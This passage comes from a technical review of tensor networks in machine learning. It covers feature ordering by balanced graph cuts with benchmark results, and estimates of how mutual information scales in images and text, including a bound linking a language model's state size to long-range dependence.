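If a poor arrangement of the features raises the entanglement, a better one should lower it. In principle, one could find a better arrangement by splitting the features into the two halves with the least entanglement between them, then splitting each half the same way, and so on. But 2,048 features have more than 10^614 equal splits, and Alexander and colleagues know of no efficient way to find the best one.

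They therefore replaced the entropy with the sum of the absolute correlations between features on opposite sides of the partition. The search then becomes a standard graph problem, the minimum balanced cut:

1. Treat each feature as a node in a graph and connect every pair, with the absolute correlation as the weight of the edge.
2. Divide the nodes into two equal groups so that the edges between the groups have the smallest possible total weight.
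3. Assign one group to the first half of the positions and the other to the second half.
4. Repeat the division within each group until every group contains a single feature.

Suppose features 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.9, features 2 and 4 have a correlation of 0.8, and all other pairs have a correlation of 0.1. In the original order, the cut between the halves has weight 1.9. Grouping 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 reduces it to 0.4, so the algorithm chooses the order 1, 3, 2, 4. Only the edges between the new groups matter at each step, because the total correlation with features outside the current block is the same for every split. Finding the best cut is NP-hard, but existing programs find good approximations even in large graphs.

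The table lists test accuracies in percent. IGTD is an earlier heuristic that arranges tabular features into an image for convolutional networks.

| Dataset | Network | Random order | IGTD | Balanced cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands | Convolutional | 5.5 | 5.7 | 18.0 |
| | S4 | 9.4 | 12.8 | 30.1 |
| | Local attention | 7.8 | 7.0 | 12.9 |
| dna | Convolutional | 82.5 | 87.4 | 91.2 |
| | S4 | 86.4 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
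| | Local attention | 79.2 | 82.7 | 85.7 |
| semeion | Convolutional | 77.7 | 78.9 | 80.0 |
| | S4 | 82.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 |
| | Local attention | 60.9 | 67.8 | 78.0 |
| isolet | Convolutional | 91.0 | 92.0 | 92.5 |
| | S4 | 92.3 | 92.7 | 93.4 |
| | Local attention | 82.0 | 85.7 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 35.1 | 36.2 | 38.2 |

The method improved on a random order in every case and had a higher average than IGTD in all but one. On the three tabular datasets (dna, semeion and isolet), it was less accurate than XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method, which scored 96, 91 and 95.2 percent. The semeion features are pixels of handwritten digits, so the table has a hidden spatial order for the algorithm to find. Tables that mix unrelated kinds of information would be a harder test.

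With the Speech Commands features in their original order, the three networks reached 59.8, 69.6 and 48.1 percent accuracy, so rearranging the shuffled samples recovered between 13 and 34 percent of the accuracy lost to shuffling. Alexander and colleagues suspect that the remaining loss comes from properties outside their theory, such as translation invariance. This is plausible because the algorithm groups features without determining which group comes first. With 2,048 features, it produces one arbitrary order out of the 2^2047 that have the same canonical partitions. Unlike a tree with separate weights, a convolution cannot represent the same functions in all these orders.

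The results were much better in a version with 50,000 samples per recording, where the convolutional network improved from 15.0 to 65.6 percent and S4 from 18.2 to 82.2 percent. This version had more training data, and Alexander and colleagues created it by interpolating recordings of 16,000 samples, which makes neighbouring samples very similar and probably easier to identify from their correlations.

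The correlation measure is the weakest connection between the theory and the method, because it ignores the labels and considers only pairs of features. Alexander and colleagues report that its average over canonical partitions has a correlation of 0.974 with the average entropy. But they compared the two averages across increasingly shuffled versions of a single dataset, and shuffling naturally raises both. This is limited evidence that the measure identifies the best of many possible splits, and they leave a theoretical justification to future work.

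*Plastic tensor networks for interpretable generative modeling* (2025) instead keeps the features in place and adapts the tree during training. The algorithm repeatedly merges two neighbouring tensors into one with four legs, tries all three ways to split it into two again, and keeps the split with the least mutual information across the new edge.

### Mutual information in images

Mutual information measures how much one group of features reveals about another, without using labels. It equals the sum of the two groups' entropies minus their joint entropy. Convy and colleagues proved that, if different inputs have orthogonal encodings, mutual information is a lower bound on the entanglement of a tensor network whose squared output gives the probability of each input.

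"Mutual Information Scaling for Tensor Network Machine Learning" estimated the mutual information between a central square of pixels and the rest of the image. It trained a neural network to distinguish real images from composites that combined the centre of one image with the surroundings of another. For 700,000 pictures from the Tiny Images dataset, the estimate grew roughly in proportion to the side of the square up to about 18 pixels, which is an area law. The result for MNIST was unclear.

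The estimates were far too low in absolute terms. Gaussian distributions fitted to the same images gave values about five times as high, even though they include only pairwise relations. A lower bound estimated from N samples cannot exceed about log N, and Convy and colleagues calculated that such an estimator would need about 10²¹ images to reach the Gaussian value for Tiny Images. The shape of the curve is therefore better supported than its height, especially since the Gaussian fit also followed an area law.

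Lu, Kanász-Nagy and colleagues (2021), in *Tensor networks and efficient descriptions of classical data*, found something close to an area law in MNIST after shifting the digits randomly. An area law would require the mutual information between the top and bottom parts of an image to level off as the cut between them moves down. It never levelled off in Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, so mutual information may grow faster than an area law allows in realistic images.

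Even under an area law, where mutual information is proportional to the side of a square block, a tree's width would have to grow exponentially with the side. This is because the limit of ln R applies to every square block that matches the pooling windows, however large it is. Convy and colleagues consider two-dimensional grids of tensors the best match for images. But this argument concerns models of the full distribution of images, and a classifier doesn't need to reproduce every dependence between pixels.

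Two papers from 2025 measure the entanglement of single images instead of datasets. *Typical Machine Learning Datasets as Low-Depth Quantum Circuits* (2025) encodes 174 high-resolution photographs as quantum states. The entropy of random states grows linearly with the number of qubits, but the entropies of these image states behave quite differently. *Tensor network methods for quantum-inspired image processing and classical optics* (2025) represents an image with indices ordered from coarse to fine detail and finds that trees compress noisy images more efficiently than chains. It includes no benchmark across large and varied collections of images. Both papers concern how compactly a network can store one image, which is a different question from how well a network can classify many.

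### Mutual information in text

Text has much stronger long-range dependence. In Wikipedia passages of up to 200 words, Lu and colleagues found that the mutual information between a passage's beginning and the rest initially grew as the beginning's length to the power 0.82. This is close to a volume law, and they concluded that chains and trees of tensors are unsuitable for long texts.

Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) argue in *L²M* that these estimates are biased. They report that the first 50 words appeared to share more information with the next 50 than with the next 150, which is impossible because the next 150 include the next 50. For their own estimates, they compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B assigns to the second half of a passage with and without the first half. In books published before 1919 and in Wikipedia, the mutual information between the halves grew as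 a power of the passage's length across thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words).

Correlations between pairs of words cannot replace this measurement. If every word in a text is a copy of one random word, every pair is perfectly correlated, but the two halves share only the information in a single word. Chen and colleagues also constructed two families of Gaussian distributions whose pairwise mutual information falls with distance in the same way, but the mutual information between the halves grows as a power of the length in one family and only logarithmically in the other. The correlation measure for rearranging features has the same limitation, because it does not show whether correlated pairs all share the same information or each add their own.

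Chen and colleagues proved that the mutual information a language model can capture between the two halves of a text is at most proportional to the size of its stored state, plus a constant. The state limits the model much as the bond dimension limits a tensor train. A transformer stores keys and values for every earlier token, so its state grows with the text. Recurrent and state-space models have a fixed-size state, so they need to be larger for longer texts.

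On 4,096-token passages from the same collection of books, a transformer with 125 million parameters and a state-space model with 130 million predicted early tokens about equally well, but the transformer predicted later ones better. A transformer with 355 million parameters was worse than a state-space model with 790 million on early tokens, but about as good towards the end of the passage. Chen and colleagues caution that a large enough state is necessary but not sufficient for good predictions, and that the larger state-space model can still take less computation to run.
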